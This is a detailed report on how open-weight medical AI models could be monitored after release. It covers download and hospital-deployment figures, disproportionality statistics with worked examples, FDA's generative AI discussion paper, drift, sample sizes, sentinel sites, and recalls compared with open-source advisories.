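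Such copies account for a lot of use. Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. Among models less than a year old at the end of that period, the most downloaded publisher was lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of downloads. It supplies ready-to-run copies of other developers' models for LM Studio, a free chat program. Longpre and colleagues sometimes credit each download to the original model instead, which is better for estimating exposure. If a flaw comes from Google's training, the patients exposed to it include everyone who used a copy from lmstudio-community.

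Most derivatives have very few downloads. Longpre and colleagues excluded every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than half of the models on the hub but only 2.4% of the downloads. This cutoff would usually exclude a model that one clinic fine-tuned and uploaded.

### Surveys of hospitals that run DeepSeek

Surveys of hospitals come closer to measuring exposure because they at least count places with patients. China is a good place for such surveys because many hospitals there announced on their websites or on WeChat, a messaging app, that they had installed DeepSeek, a family of general open-weight models from a Chinese company. The company released its R1 model in January 2025. A journal comment, *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025), counted nearly 90 large referral hospitals that had installed DeepSeek. The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals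 is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025) reported that at least 300 hospitals of all kinds had done so by early March.

For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (2025), Jiang, Wang and colleagues searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's top 100 hospitals in May 2025 and again in late June. They found 58 DeepSeek installations in 48 hospitals, 37 of which had appeared within a month of the first. Hospitals listed diagnosis as a purpose for 60% of the installations and advice on treatment or medication for 40%. At least 64% ran on the hospital's own systems, where the company can't see them. Hospitals didn't disclose which version they used for 55% of the installations.

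The version matters because "DeepSeek" can mean several quite different models. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, collected WeChat announcements from 20 January to 20 March 2025. Of the six leading hospitals that gave a size, five ran the full R1, with 671 billion weights, and one ran a version with 32 billion. Of ten hospitals at other levels, only two ran the full model. The rest used versions with 70 or 32 billion weights, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen to imitate R1. For example, a hospital in Beihai that says it runs DeepSeek-R1 is running a Qwen model with extra training.

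Both studies relied on announcements, and hospitals are more likely to announce a new system than to report that their doctors don't use it. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*, surveyed staff instead. They recruited 571 medical professionals at 102 institutions through professional networks and online platforms, and submitted the results for publication in May 2026. Of all respondents, 43.3% said their institution had installed DeepSeek, but 80.4% had never used it to write clinical notes, though some of them may have used it for diagnosis. People who answer an online survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so actual use could be even lower.

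A usable estimate of how much hospitals use DeepSeek needs the number of patients for whom someone consulted the model, which only the hospitals' own logs could provide. Multiplying the number of hospitals with DeepSeek by the number of patients they treat would wrongly include patients for whom no one consulted it.

### Finding a signal without a denominator

Drug safety centres often lack good exposure figures too, particularly when they pool reports from many countries. They therefore use disproportionality analysis, which checks whether a harm such as liver damage makes up an unusually large share of the reports on a drug, rather than how often the drug causes it. An unusually large share is a signal, meaning a reason to investigate. FDA publishes a quarterly list of possible signals from its drug reports. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* warns that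 a drug's appearance on the list doesn't mean the agency has found that it causes the harm. After investigating, FDA may change the label, restrict the drug or decide that nothing is wrong.

The main methods all start from counts of reports, as Mukhopadhyay and Markatou (2025), in *SurVigilance*, explain in describing a tool that collects data from seven safety databases. For dosing errors and one AI model, the counts would form this two-by-two table:

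| | Dosing errors | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model | a | b | a + b |
| All other models | c | d | c + d |

The **proportional reporting ratio** (PRR) compares the share of dosing errors in the two rows:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

The **reporting odds ratio** (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = ad/bc

The **information component** (IC), which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses for VigiBase, compares the number of reports with the number expected if the model and the problem had nothing to do with each other. With N reports in total, the expected number is E = (a + b)(a + c)/N, and

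IC = log₂[(a + 0.5)/(E + 0.5)]

An IC of 0 means there were as many reports as expected, and an IC of 1 means there were about twice as many. Adding 0.5 to the observed and expected counts pulls the IC towards zero when there are few reports, so a single odd case doesn't trigger an alert.

Exposure cancels out of these calculations. Suppose doctors use a model on n patients, it makes dosing errors in a share p of them and other errors in a share q, and doctors report a share r of all errors. Then a = npr and b = nqr, so a/(a + b) = p/(p + q), which doesn't depend on n or r. The ROR stays the same even if doctors report overdoses ten times as readily as vague advice, as long as they do so for every model, because the factor of ten multiplies both a and c and cancels.

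Disproportionality can find a model that makes unusually many errors of one kind, but not one that makes more errors of every kind in equal proportion. If a model makes twice as many errors of every kind as its rivals, the mix of its reports looks normal and the PRR is 1.

Each measure has a usual threshold:

| Measure | Usual threshold for a signal |
|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with at least three reports and a chi-squared value of at least 4 |
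| ROR | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 1, often with at least three reports |
| IC | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 |

Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, and chance alone would give a value of 4 or more a little less than 5% of the time. These thresholds are conventions for sorting a long list. When British researchers proposed the PRR threshold in 2001, they tried it on Yellow Card reports for 15 new drugs and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% came from the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further investigation.

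### An invented example

Suppose a database holds 840 reports on medical AI models. Forty concern one model, and 12 of those describe dosing errors. The other 800 concern other models, and 60 of those describe dosing errors.

| | Dosing errors | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| All other models | 60 | 740 | 800 |

Dosing errors make up 30% of the reports on this model and 7.5% of the reports on the others, so the PRR is 0.30/0.075 = 4.0. Chi-squared, with the standard correction for small numbers, is 21.8. The ROR is (12 × 740)/(28 × 60), or 5.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 10.9. The expected number of dosing reports is 40 × 72/840, or 3.4, which gives an IC of 1.7 with a lower limit of about 0.7. These results are well above the thresholds for all three tests.

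Now suppose the 40 reports don't all use the same name. The model has eight derivatives, and people reported whatever name their software displayed. Each derivative has five reports. Four derivatives have two dosing errors each and the other four have one each, which still makes 12.

| Name in the report | Dosing errors | All reports | PRR | At least three dosing reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives 1 to 4, each | 2 | 5 | 4.8 | No |
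| Derivatives 5 to 8, each | 1 | 5 | 2.4 | No |
| All eight together | 12 | 40 | 4.0 | Yes |

All eight derivatives have a PRR above 2, but each has fewer than the minimum of three reports and fails the chi-squared test, with a value below 3. The IC doesn't flag them either, because its lower limit is below zero for each. A computer that screened the database by name would flag none of them, even though the database contains all the evidence.

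Without the minimum number of reports, a derivative with a single report about a dosing error would have a PRR above 11, and the screening staff would spend their time on coincidences. But the minimum works less well for derivatives than for drugs, because a name in a drug database covers thousands of patients, while the name of a derivative may cover one clinic.

Twelve reports would also mean that many more errors had happened. If doctors reported 6% of dosing errors, the median reporting rate for medicines, there would have been about 12/0.06 = 200 errors. The middle half of the studies found reporting rates between 2% and 18%, which would put the number between about 67 and 600. None of these counts can be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many patients' doses the eight derivatives suggested.

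Filling in this table from real drug reports would be hard, because someone would have to search the descriptions for model names and guess which names belong together. Outside researchers would have even less data. Mukhopadhyay and Markatou note that the public databases of the WHO, the Netherlands and Denmark give totals for each drug but not the individual reports.

### When to pool reports by model family

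Drug safety centres already decide how widely to pool reports, and the right level depends on where the fault could have entered. For a side effect of amoxicillin itself, they combine reports for every brand, and an entry on FDA's quarterly list can cover generic versions along with the original. For a contaminated batch, they compare reports for that batch with reports for the rest.

Reviewers should group reports by the likely source of the error. If several derivatives of MedGemma ignore kidney function when they suggest doses, a reviewer should pool the reports on them, because Google's training or the underlying Gemma model could explain the shared error. If the errors began after one account uploaded a 4-bit copy, the reviewer should pool reports on all models made from that copy and compare them with reports on the rest of the family. The reviewer should group reports about a faulty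 instruction in one app under that app, even if other apps use the same weights.

Pooling reports works only if the reviewer knows which models are related. The labels on Hugging Face come from uploaders, who may leave them out, and fingerprints can identify only some of the missing relationships. A merged model has two parents, so its reports belong to two families. A distilled model's family is a matter of judgement. The 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, for example, got its structure and original weights from Qwen and much of its reasoning from R1. An error about a drug might come from either, so it would be best to try both groupings. If a report names the model only as "DeepSeek", as many hospital announcements do, the reviewer can't tell which version was used.

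Pooling can also hide a dangerous copy among safe relatives. In another invented example, a family has 100 reports and one compressed copy is responsible for most of its dosing errors:

| | Dosing errors | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compressed copy | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| The rest of its family | 4 | 90 | 4.4% |
| The whole family | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| All other models | 60 | 800 | 7.5% |

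The whole family has a PRR of only 1.3, but the compressed copy has a PRR of 8.3 when compared with everything else in the database. A reviewer who looked only at the family would clear it, leaving the copy in use.

The sensible course is to test every level, from the single file up to the general model behind the family, but this means many more tests and false alarms. If a database sorted errors into 50 types, MedGemma's 1,000 or more derivatives would give at least 50,000 combinations. Mukhopadhyay and Markatou mention TreeScan, a method that searches all the branches of a tree for an excess of cases and adjusts for the number of branches searched. Researchers usually apply it to trees of diagnoses or drugs, but it would also suit a tree of models well, except for merged models.

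### Publicity, duplicates and the wrong comparison

Reports rise when people hear about a problem, whether or not the problem has grown. In 2007, GlaxoSmithKline changed the inactive ingredients of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, in New Zealand. The country's regulator had received 14 reports about the medicine in 30 years, but it received roughly 1,400 in the next 18 months, many of them after newspapers and television covered patients' complaints. Tests found that the new tablets contained the right amount of the active ingredient.

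A popular model could attract the same attention. Suppose a newspaper covers the dosing errors in the invented example, and doctors send in 20 more reports of old cases they had not reported. The model now has 32 dosing errors in 60 reports, and its PRR rises from 4.0 to 7.1 without any new errors. The extra reports also reduce the share of reports about other problems. If 8 of the original 40 reports described missed allergies, their share drops from 20% to 13%, which makes that problem harder to see. A reviewer can check for this by repeating the calculation with only the reports that arrived before the story. Open models may need this check often, because users discuss their failures quickly and in public.

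Duplicate reports inflate the numbers less noticeably. A doctor, a hospital and an app maker may all report the same overdose, and the doctor might correctly send it to FDA as both a drug report and a device report. If the 12 dosing reports concerned only four patients, removing the eight duplicates would leave four dosing errors in 32 reports, and the PRR would fall to 1.7. Drug safety centres look for duplicates by comparing the patient's age and sex, the dates, the drug and the reaction. These details work equally well for reports of a model's errors, but the model's name is less reliable because the doctor might write "MedGemma 2" while the hospital writes the name of a derivative.

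Twelve real cases can still be misleading if they all come from one clinic. A clinic that connected its laboratory results to the model incorrectly could get a dozen wrong doses from a model that works well everywhere else. Counting clinics as well as reports can help identify such local problems.

The hardest problem is choosing what to compare the model with. In the invented example, the comparison group was all other models. Suppose 500 of those 800 reports concern models that read X-rays and never suggest a dose. All 60 dosing errors then come from the remaining 300 reports, a share of 20%. Compared with those 300, the model's PRR is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, which is below the threshold. The original signal showed mainly that the model gives advice on doses.

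Real data would be even more lopsided, because most of the reports that Babic and colleagues found on AI devices concern a microbe-identification system and a blood glucose monitor. Almost any problem with a model that answers questions would look unusual compared with those. Comparing the model with drugs in general would have the same problem, because most drug reports describe side effects rather than bad advice.

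A fair comparison needs other models that do the same task for similar patients. A model that kidney specialists favour will have more dosing errors than one that dermatologists use, because doses are harder to get right when the kidneys are failing. For the compressed copy on the family doctor's laptop, the ideal comparison is Google's uncompressed file in similar clinics. But if only a handful of those clinics send reports, the reviewer will have too little data to make that comparison.

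## Testing performance without waiting for reports

Even a perfect reporting system collects only the errors that somebody recognises. Hospitals had used pulse oximeters, fingertip clips that estimate blood oxygen, for decades when doctors at the University of Michigan compared their readings with blood samples in 2020. When the clip showed an acceptable level, oxygen was dangerously low in 11.7% of samples from Black patients and 3.6% of samples from white patients. Nurses had no reason to report these errors because the readings looked normal.

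An open model could fail in the same way. Suppose a model that assesses moles misses 10% of melanomas on light skin and 25% on dark skin. If a dermatologist sees four dark-skinned patients with melanoma a year, the model will miss one of them on average, which looks like bad luck. To detect the difference, someone has to choose the patients in advance, establish the correct diagnosis for each and count the model's errors. This is called active surveillance, and medical device law already requires some of it.

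### Surveillance plans and ordered studies

In the EU, every device manufacturer must have a post-market surveillance plan. The plan must describe how the manufacturer will proactively and systematically collect experience with the device and trace devices that need correction. It must also set indicators and thresholds for reassessing whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. The manufacturer must either plan further clinical follow-up or justify not doing any. For higher-risk devices, the manufacturer must update its safety report every year.

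A company that sells an app for reading chest X-rays could write such a plan in a few weeks. It knows what the app is for, so it can choose an indicator, such as the share of tuberculosis cases the app detects. It also has a figure from before the launch to compare with and customers to ask. Google has no known purpose, indicator, earlier figure or customers to work with for a copy of MedGemma that someone runs on their own laptop. A hospital that uses the in-house exemption doesn't need a plan.

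US law relies more on orders. Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, FDA can order a manufacturer to study a moderate- or high-risk device after it goes on sale, for example if a failure would be reasonably likely to cause serious harm. The manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan and 15 months to start the study. In 2015, FDA used this power to make the three manufacturers of duodenoscopes test samples from cleaned instruments in hospitals. Duodenoscopes are flexible tubes that doctors pass down the throat and reuse after cleaning. In early results, up to 3% of the samples had the more dangerous kinds of bacteria, more than FDA had expected.

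Section 522 could work well against an app maker whose product FDA has classified. FDA can't use it for bare weights, because it has never put them in a risk class and there is no manufacturer to receive the order. FDA also has little capacity to do the studies itself. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a think tank paper (Coleman, 2025), reports that the agency has acknowledged limits on both its authority and its resources for such surveillance. Robert Califf, a former head of the agency, has said that FDA alone can't monitor AI after release.

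### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

FDA published its most recent ideas on 18 August 2026 in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI includes any model that writes text, so the paper covers most tools that someone might build from MedGemma or LingSante. The paper is not guidance, and FDA leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

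Before approval, a manufacturer would test its device on a set of competencies, somewhat as medical schools test doctors, and then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements the tests might cover. One is calculation, including doses that depend on weight or kidney function, the kind of task that the compressed model on the family doctor's laptop got wrong. Others cover how a device performs for different groups of patients and whether it gives the same answer when a question is reworded.

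These results would then serve as the baseline for three kinds of monitoring:

| Method | What it involves | What a bare copy of the weights lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Re-benchmarking | Repeating the tests from time to time and comparing the scores with the thresholds set before approval | The earlier tests and thresholds |
| Clinician review | Independent clinicians check a sample of real questions and answers | A log to take the sample from |
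| Drift monitoring | Watching for a gradual decline in performance | A stream of results, and someone to watch it |

The second method resembles a proposal by FDA's advisers, who suggested at a November 2024 meeting that companies periodically review chat transcripts, according to RAPS. The new paper also raises the question of whether software could do some of the supervising.

The FDA hasn't settled who would be responsible for the monitoring. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is asking how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others.

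**More uncertainty at approval.** FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices through FDA, argues that it should. A study before launch covers one version of a model in one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The trade would also reduce companies' costs before they have any revenue. Innolitics has campaigned for it since 2024 and sells related services, but its point about the limits of pre-launch studies is a good one. FDA says much the same about fixed tests. *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (Law, 2025) reports that the agency doesn't consider them designed to predict behaviour in real use.

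The drawback is that patients use the device while the evidence is still being collected. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to accept it in practice. Lenz also thinks the monitoring might need new legal powers.

Accepting less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards would be a bad trade for open weights. Releasing a product early is reasonable only if someone is monitoring it and can withdraw it when the results are poor. Whoever releases open weights can do neither for copies that people have already downloaded, so evidence from before release matters more for open weights than for a hosted service.

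According to Innolitics, FDA would test the product as the user receives it, "not the foundation model standing alone". (A foundation model is a general model that other developers build on.) This makes sense for an app, because instructions, retrieved records and the user interface can all change the answers. But a doctor who loads MedGemma 2 into a chat program has assembled the finished product in about ten minutes, and no company will submit it to FDA. The paper's methods therefore have no baseline for that copy. The closest substitute is Google's own benchmark scores, which don't cover the compressed phone build.

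FDA also suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". A model's developer would give FDA confidential information about the model, and a company that built a device on it could, with permission, refer to the file in its own application. FDA already runs a programme for confidential device files of this kind, according to Innolitics. A model's file might contain the origin of the training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different patient groups and a promise to announce updates. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

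A master file for MedGemma would help an app maker that applies to FDA, but not a hospital whose tool falls outside device law or a researcher who wants to know which patients the model fails, because neither could read it. It also wouldn't describe a compressed copy unless whoever made the copy filed their own master file. Most of the same facts would be more useful on the public model card.

### Responses to the paper

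The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The agency hasn't announced its next step, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warned in August that formal policy could take months or years.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want the companies that make AI devices to be responsible for their safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is true of a vendor that sells a finished product, but only partly true of open weights. Google can test MedGemma 2 more thoroughly than any hospital can, but it can't see how the model performs on a particular hospital's patients.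 A hospital that builds its own tool is also a maker, so by this reasoning it would be responsible for evaluating the tool itself.

Small and rural hospitals may lack the staff and technical resources to monitor AI, the American Hospital Association said in comments on a 2025 FDA request, as reported by 24x7, a magazine for hospital equipment staff. According to MedTech Dive, the request drew more than 100 comments, in which patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies wanted FDA to use the rules it already had.

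The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to testing for general "competency" and proposes testing each device on the tasks its maker intends it to perform. This is probably the better approach for a finished product, since a high average score could hide failure at the intended task. But FDA's broader tests would better suit model weights released on their own, because these have no defined task.

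The Chamber also asks FDA not to assume that a tool is riskier just because patients use it. It argues that risk depends on whether anything checks the output before it affects care. By that standard, a model that a patient runs alone on a phone is among the riskiest of these tools, because nothing checks its output.

The Coalition for Health AI disagreed with Innolitics on this trade-off. It urged FDA both to keep rigorous review before approval and to strengthen surveillance afterwards, according to Targeted News Service.

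### Why a fixed model gets worse

A model's performance can decline even when the model itself hasn't changed, which researchers call drift. A downloaded copy of MedGemma 2 will contain exactly the same numbers in 2030, and given the same input and settings it should behave in much the same way. Digital Health Insights lists three causes of drift that FDA has in mind: changes in the patients, the data and the components of the model.

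The simplest reason a model's performance varies is that patients differ. Suppose a model detects 95% of severe cases of a disease and 80% of mild ones. It will detect 87.5% of all cases in a hospital where half are severe, but 83% in a clinic where only a fifth are. The mix of patients can also change suddenly. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because patients with COVID-19 were setting off false alarms.

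Medical practice changes too. A model that learned which antibiotics work in 2025 will keep recommending them after local bacteria have become resistant. Inputs can also change while the model stays the same. In 2021, American kidney specialists recommended a new formula for estimating kidney function that no longer includes race. The same blood test now gives a Black patient a lower estimate, which could fall below a threshold for changing a drug's dose. A model such as MedGemma 2, which writes its own queries, might find no result if a hospital renames a laboratory test in its records.

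A company that hosts a model can replace it overnight, and Innolitics suggests that device makers rerun their tests every night to catch such changes. With open weights, a hospital can run its own copy and decide when it changes, which mostly removes this common source of drift. But the copy also doesn't improve by itself, and without updates it will fall further behind medical practice each year.

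### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

Even a site that follows its patients can misread the results. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will deteriorate in the next day. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate with ordinary care. The model warns about 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat all 200, and the treatment prevents half of the deteriorations expected among them.

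| | Model runs with its warnings hidden | Doctors act on the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a warning who deteriorate | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Patients without a warning who deteriorate | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) |
| Share of deteriorations that had a warning | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The model performs equally well in both columns, and in the second it has helped to prevent 40 deteriorations. But anyone comparing the two periods would conclude that its warnings had become half as reliable, because the model looks less accurate when treatment works better. If the hospital then fine-tuned the model on the new data, the model would learn that these patients are at low risk.

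Conversely, if a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die and doctors withhold treatment as a result, the patient may die and the prediction will count as correct.

A hospital can test a model through what FDA calls shadow deployment, in which the model runs on real patients but its output is hidden from the clinicians treating them, so it can't affect their care. This is easy to justify before the hospital adopts the model but harder afterwards, when hiding a warning might harm someone. The hospital can also record which patients were treated because of a warning, or ask clinicians to judge from the patients' notes whether each warning was reasonable at the time.

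This problem affects predictions of the future more than diagnoses, because treatment doesn't change whether last week's X-ray showed tuberculosis. But a diagnostic model can look better than it is because the hospital doesn't learn about every case it missed. Suppose 100 patients have tuberculosis and the model flags 85 of them, who then have a laboratory test. The other 15 go home. If only three of those come back and get a diagnosis, the hospital's records will show that the model caught 85 of 88 cases, or 97%. To estimate the true figure, the hospital has to test some of the patients whom the model cleared.

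### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a model was right in 90% of cases last year, and a hospital wants to know if that has fallen to 85%. A few dozen cases won't settle it, because chance alone could produce a gap of that size. The standard formula for the number of cases needed in each period is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.90, p₂ is 0.85 and p̄ is their average, 0.875. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting changes in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The answer is about 686 cases in each period. Larger falls are much easier to find:

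| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Cases needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3,841 |
| 85% | 686 |
| 80% | 199 |
| 70% | 62 |

A good baseline reduces the number of new cases the hospital has to test. If a very large earlier test has established the 90% figure precisely, about 316 new cases are enough to detect a fall to 85%.

The number of cases needed rises quickly for the most important questions. To check a group that makes up a tenth of patients, a hospital needs 686 cases from that group, or about 6,860 altogether. Missed diagnoses are even harder to check, because only patients who have the disease count. If a model should miss 8% of tuberculosis cases but now misses 15%, detecting the difference takes about 325 patients with tuberculosis in each period. That means about 16,250 X-rays if one in 50 comes from a patient with the disease.

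If clinicians review 300 answers and find no dangerous ones, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be close to 1%, by the same 3/n rule that applies to rerunning a single question. A hospital that asks its model 50,000 questions a year could therefore get nearly 500 dangerous answers and still pass that review. To lower the limit to 0.1%, reviewers would need to check 3,000 answers and find no dangerous ones. These figures assume that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 70%, the true rate could be as high as about 1.4% even when a review of 300 answers finds nothing dangerous.

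Frequent testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If a hospital tests an unchanged model every month, and each test is independent with a 5% false alarm rate, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). It can set a stricter threshold for each test, but it then needs more cases to detect the same decline in performance.

### Central re-testing of public weights

Anyone can download a public model and test it. One laboratory could run the same questions on Google's original MedGemma 2, its most popular compressed copies and its main fine-tuned derivatives, then publish a score for each file hash. A doctor could use the hash to look up the score for the exact file on their laptop. The laboratory would not need a hospital, patient records or the releaser's permission, though Google's terms would still apply to it.

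Google's OSS-Fuzz is a good precedent for finding failures before they affect users. Since 2016, this free service has fed huge numbers of odd inputs into open-source programs and told the maintainers when one crashes. It covers more than 1,000 projects. Medical models are harder to test because a computer can't recognize a wrong dose as easily as a crash. A medical test needs questions with answers that experts have agreed on, and preparing them is most of the work.

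Comparing files takes fewer questions than comparing periods takes cases, because the tester can give every file the same questions. Suppose compression turns 8% of a model's answers from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, so that accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. About 343 questions would be enough to detect this, half the number of cases needed in each group if two separate groups were compared. The tester can also write questions aimed at known weaknesses. In the enoxaparin case, 343 dosing questions about patients with failing kidneys would very probably have exposed the faulty copy before any doctor used it.

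The laboratory doesn't have to test every derivative, because the popular ones account for nearly all downloads. It could offer its test as a kit that hospitals run on their own machines to check versions they have trained but not shared.

According to Innolitics, FDA's paper mentions three problems with public test questions: a model may have seen them in training, scores may be too close to the maximum to separate good models from bad, and the questions may not resemble real patients. Keeping the questions secret solves the first problem. This is easier with open models, because a tester can run them on a computer with no internet connection, while testing a hosted model means sending the questions to the company that makes it. But the questions could also leak from any hospital that receives the kit.

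The laboratory should test again when a new derivative becomes popular or when medicine changes. If medicine has changed, it must first update the questions and answers. Repeating the same questions on the same file every few months would waste time. FDA is considering whether independent organisations could run such tests and maintain the data for them, according to Arnold & Porter. It is also open to using AI models as graders if they are independent of the developer. AI graders would make a large programme affordable, but a grader derived from Gemma might share MedGemma's mistakes, so clinicians would have to check a sample of its marks.

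A central test can show that a model file gives dangerous answers to realistic questions, but not how often real users ask such questions, whether an app's instructions make the problem better or worse, or whether doctors catch the mistakes.

### Sites that follow patients

Answering those questions requires sites that record what happened to patients. Public health agencies have long used sentinel sites, a small number of clinics that agree to collect unusually complete data. During the flu season, for example, selected family doctors swab patients with symptoms, and agencies use the results to estimate flu activity across the country.

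FDA has a related system for medicines, also called Sentinel, which it built after Congress required active monitoring of drugs in 2007. FDA sends the same query to several insurers and health systems, which run it on their own records and return only summary results, so patients' files stay where they are. This way of querying records would carry over easily to AI models. The difficulty is that insurers record which patients received enoxaparin, but not whether a doctor asked MedGemma about the dose.

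A sentinel site for open models would have to log each use, including the model file's hash, in something like the MedLog format that Noori and colleagues proposed. It would then follow the patients, including some whom the model had cleared, and compare results across patient groups. It could also run new model files with their answers hidden before anyone relied on them.

One site rarely has enough cases. If a hospital treats 50 patients with tuberculosis a year, seven hospitals would need a year to collect the 325 cases in the example above. Collecting as many cases in a year from a group that makes up a tenth of those patients would take 65 hospitals. The hospitals would also have to run the same model file, or files similar enough for their results to be combined, which is hard to ensure when each hospital can download and alter its own copy. Central testing could help decide which files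 to treat as the same.

The choice of sites matters as much as the number. University hospitals are the most likely to volunteer and have the staff for the work, but errors are probably more common in small clinics with older equipment and no one to check the model. A network that left out these clinics would produce reassuring results that don't apply to them. Family doctors who use a model on a laptop could join if their chat program kept a log and they agreed to share it.

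Sentinel sites can't observe patients who consult a model at home, but they see some of them later. A skin cancer clinic could ask every new patient whether an AI model had assessed their mole, which app they used and what result it gave. If 30 out of 300 patients with melanoma had delayed their visit because a model's answer reassured them, the clinic would have strong grounds for having those models tested. It still couldn't calculate an error rate, because it never sees the people who were correctly reassured.

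## Warning users and correcting downloaded copies

When a model is shown to give dangerous answers, the people running it need to learn of the problem and then replace the model or stop using it. A company that sells a medicine or device can usually arrange this because it knows where it sent the product. Whoever releases an open model can publish a correction, but they don't know who most of the people who need it are.

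### Recalls compared with advisories

In September 2004, Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 2 million people were taking it. Merck took back stock from wholesalers and pharmacies, and doctors stopped prescribing the drug. A patient who missed the news would still have run out of tablets within weeks, and no pharmacy would have supplied more.

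Medical devices can stay in use for a long time, so the manufacturer has to reach each unit. In the United States, manufacturers write to their customers, record who replies and follow up with those who don't. They must also tell the FDA within 10 working days when they correct or remove a device to reduce a health risk. In many software recalls, the manufacturer installs a new version and the hospital keeps the machine.

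Device recalls work less well when the manufacturer doesn't know who the users are. In June 2021, Philips recalled millions of breathing machines, many of them used at home for sleep apnoea, because foam inside them could break down. Patients had often got their machines from a local supplier. In March 2022, the FDA ordered Philips to notify patients properly because it judged the company's earlier efforts inadequate.

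An open model is harder to recall than tablets or breathing machines. The file doesn't get used up, there is no stock to return, and anyone with a copy can make another. Google's terms let the company demand deletion in some circumstances, but it can't check whether anyone complies. As Tse and colleagues point out, a fix for open weights works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it.

The remaining option is an advisory, a public notice of a flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. Users have to look for the notice themselves, unlike in a recall, where the company looks for them.

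### How open-source projects handle a security flaw

Open-source projects have relied on advisories for decades, because they don't know who their users are either. The usual process has seven steps:

1. The person who finds the flaw reports it privately to the project's maintainers, so that attackers don't hear about it first.
2. The maintainers triage the report, which means that they try to reproduce the flaw and decide how urgent it is.
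3. An authorised organisation gives the flaw a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.
4. The maintainers or an outside analyst score its severity from 0 to 10, using a standard formula called CVSS.
5. The maintainers publish an advisory that lists the affected versions.
6. They release a fixed version, usually on the same day as the advisory.
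7. Automatic scanners, such as GitHub's Dependabot, compare each project's list of software packages with the published advisories and alert the owners of affected projects.

Log4Shell is a good test of this process because conditions were almost all favourable. Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep logs, and Log4Shell was a flaw that let an attacker take over a server by getting it to log specially written text. An engineer at Alibaba reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, on 24 November 2021. Apache released a fixed version by 10 December, 16 days later. The flaw was rated 10 out of 10 for severity and made headlines around the world. The first fix was incomplete, and Apache released three more versions before the end of December.

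Users moved much more slowly. An early count by Sonatype, a software security company, found that 43% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions (ITPro, *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*). More than a month after the fix, the share was roughly 30%, Apache's president told the US Senate (Security Management, *The Aftermath of Log4Shell*). Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times in 2025, and that about 13% of those downloads, or 40 million, were of vulnerable versions.

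Automated systems may inflate these counts, as they do on Hugging Face, but a check of running software gave a similar result. In late 2024, 12% of the Java applications that Contrast Security monitored still used vulnerable versions, according to ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*

One reason is that many developers didn't know they were using Log4j. According to BestHub's *How Deep Is the Log4j Vulnerability in Maven Central?*, 35,863 packages in the main Java library store depended on vulnerable code on 16 December 2021, and most had inherited it through another package. Only about 5,000 had a fix by then. A package several layers away from Log4j often had to wait for each layer in between to update.

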